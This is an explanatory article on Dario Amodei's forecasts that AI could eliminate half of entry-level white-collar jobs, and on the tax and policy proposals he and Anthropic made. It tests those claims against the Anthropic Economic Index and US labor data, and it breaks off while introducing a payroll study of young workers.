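# Dario Amodei's warnings about AI, jobs and white-collar unemployment

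## What Amodei predicted and how his wording changed

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He oversaw research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until he left with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, to start Anthropic in 2021, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He has repeated the warning many times since, in interviews and in long essays on his website, and his wording has changed.

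An entry-level white-collar job is a junior office or professional post, such as first-year analyst, paralegal or junior programmer. Official statistics have no category that matches it exactly, so no government table will show whether half of these jobs have gone. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force, meaning everyone who is working or looking for work, that has no job. It therefore doesn't count a graduate who gives up the search and goes back to college. Job displacement is the loss of jobs because machines do the work. It includes layoffs and also posts that an employer never fills, which are much harder to count because no one is dismissed.

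### The forecast of May 2025

The forecast appeared on 28 May 2025 in *Behind the Curtain*, a column by two of Axios' founders, who had interviewed Amodei at his San Francisco office. The column gives both numbers and the time window in one sentence, which it attributes to him but does not put in quotation marks. It also attributes to him, without quotation marks, a list of industries at risk that names technology, finance, law and consulting.

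Amodei has since repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs, so there is little reason to think the reporters got him wrong. But anyone testing the forecast is testing their paraphrase, which is slightly ambiguous. The range of one to five years could apply to both events or only to the rise in unemployment. Five years from publication is May 2030.

The forecast used the word "could", which gives no probability, but many people read it as a flat prediction. Quartz reported him as arguing that AI "will erase" half of these jobs. The day after the Axios column, CNN (2025) posted a video whose headline changed "half" to "all", although CNN's written account, which the local station KRDO carried, kept to half and to unemployment of up to 20 percent "in the near future".

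Amodei's own quoted words are a little different. He described a world in which cancer is cured, the budget balances and the economy grows at 10 percent a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant unemployment, although the last phrase, taken literally, is not an unemployment rate, since retired people and students have no jobs either. He was describing mass unemployment during a boom, whereas unemployment normally jumps when output falls.

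### The argument behind the numbers

Amodei bases his argument on what the models can do. He told CNN that AI was already "as good as a smart college student" at the skills junior office workers need, such as summarizing a document, turning a pile of sources into a report and writing code. He expects the models to keep improving. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, has every tool available to a person working at a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He thought it could be as little as one or two years away, but that it could also take considerably longer.

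Whether AI's abilities lead to job losses depends on how companies use them. In May 2025, Anthropic's own research showed that people were using the models mainly for augmentation, which means working with the AI on a task. Amodei expected companies to shift toward automation, which means handing the task over, in "as little as a couple of years or less". This is the shortest interval in the interview, and it refers to how companies use AI, not to when mass unemployment would arrive.

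In the Axios account, employers then act on the savings by first not opening new posts, then not replacing people who leave, and only after that replacing existing staff with AI agents, programs that carry out long pieces of work by themselves. The reporters attribute this sequence to "Amodei and others", so it is hard to tell how much of it is his. If it is right, the damage should show up in the hiring of young people well before any mass layoffs.

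Workers displaced by labor-saving machines have usually found other work, but Amodei expects AI to be harder on workers because it is broader and faster than earlier machines. He calls it a "general labor substitute for humans". The Miami Herald attributes that phrase to his remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, while Fortune attributes it to the essay he published a few days later. A factory worker replaced by a robot could, at least in principle, look for office work, but a junior lawyer replaced by AI would find finance, consulting and technology cutting back in the same few years. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei added that AI may advance too fast for the adjustments economists usually count on, such as cheaper services drawing in new customers.

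The argument depends mostly on this last step, which has gaps. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Much physical and personal work is therefore outside the core of his argument, and a displaced paralegal could move into such work, probably after retraining and perhaps for less money. The argument's assumptions about speed are also in some tension. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) explained that Amodei stops at half of entry-level jobs because human-level AI will take time to spread through the economy. Employers would therefore have to adopt AI faster than workers can retrain, but slowly enough to spare the other half of those jobs for five years. Both can be true at once, but whether they are depends on how fast thousands of employers reorganize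 their work, which the models alone don't determine.

Amodei worries about political power as well as lost income. He told Axios that the balance of power in a democracy rests on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Workers can strike or quit, and governments need the taxes they pay. If most people's work stops being worth much, they lose that leverage, and Amodei said things then become "kind of scary". A generous welfare check would not obviously fix this, because recipients would still have no valuable work to withhold.

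### What the percentages mean in people

The US labor force is about 170 million people. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). It peaked at 10 percent in 2009, after the financial crisis, and at just under 15 percent in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. The bottom of Amodei's range would therefore match the unemployment of a severe recession, and the top would be worse than anything since the Great Depression.

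The table shows how many more people would be unemployed at each end of the range. The last column shows how many entry-level white-collar jobs there would have to be for the loss of half of them to account for the whole increase.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase over June 2026 | Entry-level white-collar jobs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 7.1 million | – | – |
| 10% | 17 million | 9.9 million | about 20 million |
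| 20% | 34 million | 26.9 million | about 54 million |

The last column assumes that everyone who loses such a job, or never gets one, keeps looking for work and finds none, which is the assumption most favorable to the forecast. Even so, 54 million is about a third of all jobs in the country, more than any sensible definition of "entry-level white-collar" could include.

Twenty million, or roughly one job in eight, is harder to rule out, because there is no official count to check it against. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that finds the forecast far-fetched, provides an indirect estimate. It quoted a calculation that losing half of these jobs over five years would amount to "only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn". If churn means every job that somebody leaves or loses, which in the United States is roughly 5 million a month, six weeks of it is about 7 million jobs. Adding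 7 million people to those already unemployed would bring the unemployment rate to a little over 8 percent. A narrower meaning of churn would give a lower figure.

On this estimate, unemployment would stay below 10 percent even if the first prediction came true in full and nobody who lost a job found other work. The Axios sentence presents the two numbers as if one produced the other, but they are better read as separate forecasts, the second much larger than the first. For the second to come true, millions more people would have to be out of work. An ordinary recession could cause that, but Amodei's scenario has the economy growing at 10 percent a year. That leaves the displacement of workers well above entry level, which he did not describe openly until the following January.

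### From 60 Minutes to December 2026

Amodei's forecast about jobs barely changed for the rest of 2025. He gave Axios a second interview in September, at the site's AI conference in Washington. Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) again reported his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and send unemployment "soaring", but gave no figure for unemployment.

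In November he appeared on the CBS program 60 Minutes. In the written account from CBS News, half of the jobs disappear and unemployment spikes within the next five years, but there is no figure for unemployment, as in the Axios report from September. He added a condition, saying that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine that there would not be "some significant job impact". That statement is much weaker than the prediction the program attached it to, and almost nobody would dispute it.

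*The Adolescence of Technology* followed in January 2026. Kahn reported that Amodei repeated the forecast of 50 percent within one to five years, both in the essay and on stage at Davos the week before. Counting five years from January 2026 moves the deadline to January 2031, eight months after the original one. May 2030 is the fairer date to hold the forecast to, since the deadline would keep moving if every interview restarted the count.

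The essay was darker in tone. Lichtenberg summarized it as saying that AI would displace work from the lower skill levels upward and might leave a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or earn very little. This would extend displacement beyond junior posts, as the arithmetic requires. But the essay also contains Amodei's broadest disclaimer, a statement near the start that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Readers tended to overlook this. Kahn, for example, reported him as writing that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", although the essay's passage on timing allows for considerably longer.

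Amodei seemed to change course on 5 May 2026, when he spoke beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic financial services briefing in New York. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quoted him as saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". He said this remainder expands to fill the working day and makes people ten times as productive.

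Amodei drew on Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If a machine does a share *p* of a job instantly, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, which is ten times when *p* is 0.9. The Jevons paradox is named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper use led to more use. The hope is that cheaper legal advice will likewise bring in enough new clients to keep lawyers busy.

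How busy workers stay depends on how much demand grows. A firm of 100 lawyers who each become ten times as productive will keep all 100 only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. If clients buy three times as much, 30 lawyers can do it. Amodei did not estimate which is more likely. He also qualified the idea almost at once, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under that much strain can produce "this big disruption".

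Lichtenberg's headline said that Amodei was "changing the narrative", and the article offered two possible motives: new evidence had moved him, or talk of a bloodbath had become too damaging for a company that was suing the Pentagon. His remarks alone do not show which is right. The change was one of emphasis, and smaller than it looked. In his January essay, Amodei had already written that companies could choose between doing the same with fewer people and doing more with the same people, and he made the same point to an audience of financial journalists in New York. He did not mention the 50 percent figure or the time window there, but he did not withdraw them either.

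A month later, Amodei again emphasized the risk of job loss. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied a set of policy proposals from Anthropic, he wrote of "a decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and suggested that this might be an intrinsic property of a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. He said he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and issued the warnings so that governments and companies could prepare.

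Lichtenberg's description of this as a re-escalation is only partly right. The claim did grow stronger on duration, since the Axios column described a spike in unemployment, which implies a temporary rise, whereas the June essay describes lasting losses. On everything else it grew weaker, or at least vaguer. His account of the risk has no percentage and no date, and "decent possibility" is only slightly closer to a probability than "could". No jobs report between now and 2030 could refute the new claim, which makes it less useful in that respect than the May 2025 version, loose as that was.

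Amodei gave no new numbers when he publicly restated his warnings in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower gains in AI capability, Amodei (2026) listed "serious economic disruption" among the technology's risks, alongside loss of control and misuse. That month Anthropic published three scenarios for the US job market. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, drew the headline figure of one in five within four years from these scenarios. Amodei's earlier forecast covered half of entry-level white-collar jobs, whereas this figure covers a fifth of white-collar jobs at every level, which could well be more jobs. It also comes from a scenario, which describes what would follow from certain assumptions without asserting that they will hold.

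Amodei most recently restated his warning in the first week of December 2026, shortly after Anthropic's stock market listing. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 6 December post on X in which he opposed a pause by the United States alone. Apparently in the same post, he linked jobs to how fast companies deploy AI. The short summaries differ on what he meant. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reports that he expects employment risks may hold deployment back. *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, reports that he advises that deployment may need to slow down for the sake of jobs. If the second reading is correct, Amodei's position has shifted somewhat since his first interview with Axios, when he said of AI's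 advance that "you can't just step in front of the train and stop it" and asked only that people steer it.

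## The taxes and other policies he proposed

Amodei proposed a tax in the May 2025 Axios interview in which he made the forecast. He said that spreading the wealth from AI would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". Over the next year he and Anthropic added many other measures, and the tax became one of the last on the list.

### The token tax

Under the token tax, an AI company would pay the government perhaps 3 percent of its revenue from each use of its models, and the government would redistribute the money "in some way". Amodei did not say who would receive it. The name is slightly misleading because the tax applies to revenue, not tokens, which are the units of text that a model processes. At that rate, a customer who spends $100 on a model would generate $3 of tax, however many tokens the $100 buys. A fixed charge per token would take a growing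 share of the price as tokens became cheaper.

Axios added that the tax could raise "trillions of dollars" if AI advances as Amodei expects. That sentence is the reporters' own, and it asks a great deal of a 3 percent tax. Raising $1 trillion takes about $33 trillion of AI revenue, which is more than the whole US economy produces in a year. The article gives no period, and over a decade the claim is less far-fetched: $2 trillion in ten years requires average AI revenue of $6.7 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of current US GDP. The boom Amodei describes would help too. After ten years of 10 percent growth, GDP would be around $80 trillion, and the tax would raise $1 trillion a year if AI revenue equaled about 40 percent of it. (The comparison is rough, since AI companies also sell abroad and GDP leaves out sales of inputs from one company to another.)

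A smaller sum might still be useful, depending on how many people need it. At 10 percent unemployment, paying each of the 9.9 million additional unemployed people $30,000 a year would cost about $300 billion. A 3 percent token tax would raise that much only if AI revenue reached $10 trillion. On revenue of $1 trillion, it would raise $30 billion, or about $3,000 a person. The tax could therefore supplement unemployment benefits, but at that rate it could not replace many salaries until AI became one of the largest parts of the economy.

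It is also unclear who would bear the cost. The AI company would pay the tax but could raise its prices to compensate, especially if its competitors owed the same tax. Amodei said the tax is "not in my economic interest", which is true only of the part his company could not pass on to customers. Because the tax is on revenue, even a company that is losing money would owe it. A company that takes in $10 billion and spends $12 billion would owe $300 million under the token tax and nothing under a tax on profits.

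Someone would also have to define AI revenue. An office software subscription may include an AI assistant, and a search engine may sell advertising next to answers that a model wrote. The tax authority would have to decide what share of each price to count. If a software company buys access to a model and resells it as part of its own product, the government could tax the same use twice. And a bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers pays no AI company, although it may replace as many clerks as a bank that buys access.

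The United States could tax AI sales to American customers wherever the seller is based, as many countries do with digital services, but collecting from a company with no American office is difficult. A tax on American companies alone would give customers a reason to switch to foreign models.

Even a well-drafted token tax would treat a model that helps a junior lawyer the same as one that replaces her. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the general problem a year later in its Economic Policy Framework, a set of proposals for US policy. It wrote that broad measures are simple but may be imprecise, while measures tied to actual displacement are better targeted but harder to administer.

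### The argument to billionaires

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argued for progressive taxation, with higher rates for those who have more. He thought the tax could be general or could target the outsize profits he expects AI companies to make (Fortune, 2026). Unlike the token tax, a tax on AI profits would collect nothing until those profits arrive. Fortune reported that most companies focused on building AI models were then deeply unprofitable, and that Anthropic had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. If entry-level jobs disappeared before then, a tax on AI profits would do little to help the first people affected.

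Amodei expected wealthy people to resist the tax, so he offered the world's billionaires a "pragmatic argument" that if they don't support a good version, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed ...". "Inevitably" is far too strong for a political prediction. The prediction also conflicts with his own worry that workers will lose their political leverage once their labor has lost its value, because billionaires would then have less to fear from a mob. The argument is therefore strongest now, while most voters still have jobs, which is a reason to pass a tax before mass displacement.

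### Openness about jobs and about safety tests

Amodei has also asked for transparency about what AI is doing to jobs. "The first step is warn," he told Axios, adding that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He hoped other companies would follow Anthropic in publishing data on how people use their models.

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the government to require this. The framework calls for rules that would make AI developers and other firms, including Anthropic, disclose how they deploy AI and how it affects their workers. It also calls for a small government unit to track AI in each sector of the economy and flag early signs of trouble. A legal requirement would fill a gap, because an AI company can see what its customers ask a model to do but usually can't see whether they then hire fewer people.

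Amodei also wants AI developers to disclose how they test their models for danger. He argued for this in a guest essay in The New York Times on 5 June 2025, a week after the Axios column. In it, he opposed a provision in President Trump's policy bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he urged lawmakers to write transparency rules for AI companies instead. His reason, quoted in Fortune (2025), was that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, while "in 10 years, all bets are off". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision that July.

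A year later he thought disclosure was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic had favored it because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules would probably have missed the important risks. For that reason, the company supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that the most advanced systems pose serious risks to cybersecurity. Amodei now wants the government to treat such models as it treats aircraft, requiring qualified outsiders to test them and having the power to block their release.

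That power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would not cover unemployment, so a model that passed all the safety tests would go on sale even if it could do the work of a million paralegals. The government would have to deal with any job losses through economic policy.

### The Economic Policy Framework

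The plan Anthropic published alongside the essay includes capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). It sorts policies into three levels according to the unemployment rate, which Anthropic chose because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of national income, since people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

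| Unemployment | Measures Anthropic supports | Measures it lists only as candidates |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, retention tax credits, training grants, easier licensing, better job matching | – |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid to hard-hit sectors, basic-needs payments, a managed pace of displacement | – |
| Above historical peaks | Extended income support, public spending on care and other community work | Levies on AI use, higher capital gains tax, consumption and digital taxes, basic income, sovereign wealth funds, worker ownership |

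**At about 5 percent**, the main proposal is a capital account for every American. The federal government has already begun to open investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults entering work and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. Holders could use the money to retrain or move for a job. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, but Anthropic would also let them hold shares in AI companies.

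According to the framework, these accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and about $7,600 in thirty. Someone who loses a job before 2030 would therefore get little more than the original deposit. The size of that deposit matters much more than its growth, but the framework does not include a figure for it.

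Wage insurance would act faster. It tops up the income of a displaced worker who accepts a lower-paid job. If a paralegal who earned $60,000 takes a job at $45,000, the government makes up some or all of the $15,000 difference, up to a cap and for a limited time. It is meant to encourage people to start a new career early instead of holding out for their old salary.

As evidence in favor, Anthropic cites a 2024 American study by Hyman and colleagues, which found that wage insurance got people back to work and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. It also cites Bloom and colleagues' 2001 study of a Canadian experiment and Brussig and colleagues' 2006 evaluation of a German program, whose results it calls "less encouraging". The American study looked at workers of about 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. They had long careers behind them, and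 other jobs were available. A graduate who has never been hired has no earlier wage to insure, and if AI replaced workers in most fields at once, there would be fewer jobs to move into.

Retention tax credits have a similar limitation. They would reward companies that adopt AI and move their existing workers into substantially different roles, but they would do nothing for jobs that companies never advertise, and they might even slow recruitment. If displacement begins with reduced hiring, as the Axios account suggests, young people would gain less than older workers. Anthropic cites research suggesting that such incentives can preserve jobs in a crisis but can also prop up unproductive firms, and it warns of fraud.

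Training grants are more relevant to them. Anthropic says that traditional government retraining has a mixed record, but that shorter programs connected to particular employers have raised incomes significantly.

**If unemployment reaches about 10 percent**, the bottom of the range Amodei forecast in May 2025, the main measure is longer unemployment insurance. A program from 1970 already extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It cites evidence from the 2008 recession and the pandemic that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

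Unemployment insurance normally requires a work history, so most new graduates can't claim it. The framework addresses this with basic-needs relief, a monthly payment for people who have used up their benefits and for new entrants who have searched for work for some time without success. People who take jobs in fields that are short of workers, such as health care and teaching, would get more. Of the measures at the first two levels, basic-needs relief best fits the forecast about entry-level jobs.

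Anthropic also says that at this level it would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace of displacement. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. The framework doesn't say what the rules would be. A limit on layoffs wouldn't cover jobs that companies leave unfilled, and a limit on AI use would also restrict companies that use it to expand. Officials would have to distinguish jobs lost to AI from those lost to an ordinary recession, which economists find hard even in hindsight.

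The third level applies when unemployment rises above historical peaks, but it is unclear which peak counts. It could be the pandemic's or that of 1933, which economists put at about 25 percent. If it is the 1933 peak, even unemployment at the top of Amodei's range would not trigger this level.

Anthropic would begin with existing programs. It would make unemployment benefits last longer and gradually move them toward the same amount for everyone, since it is hard to justify paying people based on a salary they last earned years ago. It also wants more public spending on work that AI is less likely to take over, partly to keep paid jobs available for people who want them.

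The argument for new taxes is that governments tax wages more heavily than profits and investment income, so they could lose revenue if income shifts from workers to owners of capital. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income and pay 30 percent tax on it, while owners of capital receive 40 percent and pay 15 percent. The government collects 24 percent of national income. If the workers' share falls to 40 percent and the rates stay the same, it collects 21 percent, just as more people need support. Fast growth could still leave it with more money in total. Anthropic takes the general argument from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood.

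Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for paying these costs. The options it lists include a tax on AI use (measured by tokens, computing power or revenue), a higher capital gains tax and broad consumption taxes. To distribute the money, it lists universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and sovereign wealth funds that would invest in AI on the public's behalf. Amodei is only slightly firmer in his essay, where he writes that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if job losses are large and permanent. In May 2025 he had called a token tax a "reasonable solution to the problem". A year later Anthropic presented it as one option to study for the worst case, although the company added that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share".

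Amodei's company committed $350 million of its own money. $200 million goes to a research fund for trials and evaluations of promising public policies, and $150 million pays for a national fellowship program in which people early in their careers help communities benefit from AI. If unemployment reached 10 percent, the whole sum would come to about $35 for each of the 9.9 million additional unemployed people, so it can't replace public income support. The research money could still be valuable because there is little evidence for several of the framework's own measures.

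### Washington prefers shares

In Washington, meanwhile, the discussion was about public ownership of AI companies. In the first week of June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the leading companies, payable in stock. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been urging the administration toward public stakes for the past year, and that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Trump told reporters on 5 June that the idea "would be a beautiful thing". David Sacks, previously Trump's chief adviser on AI, however, criticized Sanders' proposal and warned against nationalization, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

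On 10 June Trump said he would soon meet "the top 12 or 15 executives" to discuss "giving back something to the public", and predicted that the companies would agree. Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026) called this an apparent reference to government stakes, but Trump did not explain what he meant. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried that government investment in particular companies could skew competition, according to ThePrint's *Trump wants AI companies to share their wealth with the public*. Reuters' *Explainer-Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) listed targeted taxes among the proposed routes, along with government seats on company boards and federal funding in exchange for shares.

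The proposals would raise very different sums. OpenAI was then seeking a stock market valuation of up to $1 trillion, the Miami Herald reported. At $1 trillion, Sanders's tax would give the public $500 billion of stock from OpenAI alone if it applied to a company's whole value. A token tax would have to cover almost $17 trillion of revenue to raise as much. A 1 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $10 billion, which the token tax would raise on about $330 billion of revenue.

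Owning shares in AI companies would also give the government a conflict of interest, because it would gain from their rapid growth while having to judge whether they should slow down. A 3 percent revenue tax would have some of the same effect, but much less than a 50 percent stake. Anthropic's capital accounts would avoid part of the problem by giving AI shares to individuals instead of the Treasury.

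### Slower deployment is not a pause

Amodei's December 2026 remarks on jobs concern the speed of deployment, which EconoTimes and 格隆汇 both treat separately from a pause in AI development.

Jobs could keep disappearing during a pause in the development of more capable models, because today's models would stay on sale and employers could go on finding new uses for them. Slower deployment of models in workplaces could protect jobs even while laboratories continued to train better ones.

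His reasons for slowing development have mostly been about safety. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training" and that the purpose was to give safety work time to catch up. In the December post, according to AsiaOne, he said that the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low" but that "we should try", and that a pause could give researchers at least another year or two. The week before, Anthropic had announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. That rule does not slow a bank or law firm that is replacing its junior staff.

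Slowing deployment to protect jobs is closer to the framework's proposal to manage the pace of displacement. Anthropic reserved that measure for unemployment of around 10 percent, more than double the June 2026 rate. If Amodei meant that companies should slow down now, he was going further than his own company's proposals. Neither EconoTimes nor 格隆汇 reports what unemployment rate he thinks should trigger the slowdown or who would enforce it.

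## What Anthropic's usage data and US job figures show

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, eighteen months after Amodei's forecast and slightly lower than in June. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment can fall because people give up looking for work, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported that the labor force shrank by 178,000. Even if all of those people had kept looking and found nothing, the rate would have been only about 4.1 percent.

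An unemployment rate of 4 percent rules out mass unemployment so far, but it could hide heavy job losses among junior office workers, who are only part of the labor force. Finding any such losses requires measuring which work AI is doing, then checking whether employers still hire people to do it.

### How the Economic Index works

The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people use Claude for. Anthropic samples conversations and has Claude analyze them in a system that gives researchers totals instead of individual transcripts. Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's list of what people in each occupation do. It then labels the conversation as augmentation or automation, based on how the user worked with Claude.

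Suppose a programmer pastes in code that keeps crashing and asks Claude to fix it. If the conversation is sampled, Claude would probably match it to the task of modifying software to correct errors, which made up 6 percent of chat use in November 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of interaction, and Claude assigns one to the conversation. If the programmer takes the corrected code and leaves, the conversation is "directive". If she runs the code, reports a new error and has Claude try again, it is a "feedback loop". Both types count as automation. The conversation counts as augmentation if she asks why the code crashed, works out the fix together with Claude, or writes the fix herself and asks Claude to check it. Anthropic publishes the share of conversations for each task and each type.

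Automation and augmentation are hard to tell apart. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Anthropic classes this as a feedback loop, and so as automation, although many people would call it working on an email together. Matching a conversation to a task also doesn't identify the user's job. A student fixing her programming homework adds to the count for a programmer's task just as a professional does, unless the researchers separate out work use.

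### Augmentation and automation since 2025

The first report, in February 2025, drew on millions of chat conversations from the preceding weeks. The September 2025 report used 1 million chat conversations, and the March 2026 report sampled 1 million from chat and the programming interface. The table shows how the shares changed in chat, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*. A few percent of conversations fit neither class.

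| Chat conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation for the first time, a shift like the one Amodei had predicted three months earlier, but by November it had fallen back. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory across conversations, had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. It thought the underlying trend was still toward automation, but that the August figure had overstated its speed. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that augmentation in chat rose slightly again in February 2026.

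Some of this change comes from how Anthropic measured automation. It classified the August conversations with a newer Claude model than it had used for its March 2025 report. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the older model, they measured automation at 45 percent instead of 49. That four-point difference is as large as the fall in automation between August and November.

The mix of users and products changed too. Programmers have been moving their work from the chat window to Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code with less supervision. Anthropic counts its traffic under the programming interface. When highly automated work leaves the chat window, augmentation's share of the remaining chats rises even if nobody works more collaboratively. Claude Code also splits one job into many small requests, and the Index labels each as a separate task. Timing also matters,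 since the February sample covered a single week when students in some countries were on winter break.

Business use is more relevant to Amodei's argument, because employers decide whom to hire. Most customers of the programming interface are businesses that build Claude into their own software. In August 2025, 77 percent of use through the interface was automation, compared with about half of chat use. A company that has Claude answer billing questions, for example, doesn't need an employee to read every reply. Office and administrative work, such as processing documents and managing email, grew to 13 percent of the interface's traffic by November. The automated share fell sharply between November and February 2026, although businesses still delegated far more than chat users did. It is hard to know how much of the fall reflects the influx from Claude Code.

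Anthropic's next report, which covers spring 2026, doesn't continue the series in the table because the company had switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling, added a classifier for what each conversation produces, and combined chat with Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. The report does show that the amount of back-and-forth can differ greatly between products. A typical blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

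It also included a survey of about 9,700 users. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60 percent. The respondents were far from typical workers, since about 30 percent had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of employed Americans. The survey also measured expectations rather than actual layoffs.

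According to the Index, by February 2026 people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in each of 49 percent of occupations. A task counted if enough users had given it to Claude, whether or not they worked in that occupation. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of all workers had handed over a quarter of their work, or that their employers needed fewer of them. The Index also leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini instead, and Claude attracts an unusually large number of programmers.

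### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to connect usage to jobs in *Labor market impacts of AI* by combining the Index with earlier ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up. Their measure, observed exposure, is roughly the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks people already give Claude at work. Automated use gets full weight, and augmentation, where users collaborate with Claude, gets half. An occupation that spends half its time on a task that users fully automate and a quarter on one where they only collaborate with Claude has an exposure of 0.5 + (0.25 × 0.5), or about 63 percent.

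Computer programmers have the highest measured exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have no measured exposure. Use is well short of what seems technically possible. Claude covers 33 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but a language model could do 94 percent according to the earlier ratings.

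Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. They looked at how the gap changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If high interest rates add one point to unemployment in both groups, the gap stays the same, so the increase isn't counted as an effect of AI. But the method can't separate the effect of AI from a shock that hits office jobs harder than kitchen jobs, and it would miss any AI effect that raised unemployment equally in both groups.

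The gap did not change significantly. The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a small effect but not the one Amodei forecast. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, unemployment in the exposed quarter would rise from 3 to 43 percent, and the national rate would reach 13 percent, within his forecast range.

Many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation, so they don't appear in the exposed group. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs each month. On average, these workers entered highly exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, with no such fall among older workers. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who didn't enter these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different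 ones or returned to college.

An occupation can also lose jobs without causing much unemployment. Suppose a call center with 100 workers stops replacing people who leave, and 20 leave over two years. If all 20 find sales or office jobs at lower pay, the call center has lost a fifth of its jobs and the workers have lost income, but none of them counts as unemployed.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

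The best evidence for Amodei's forecast comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, mainly using the same ratings of what a language model could speed up.

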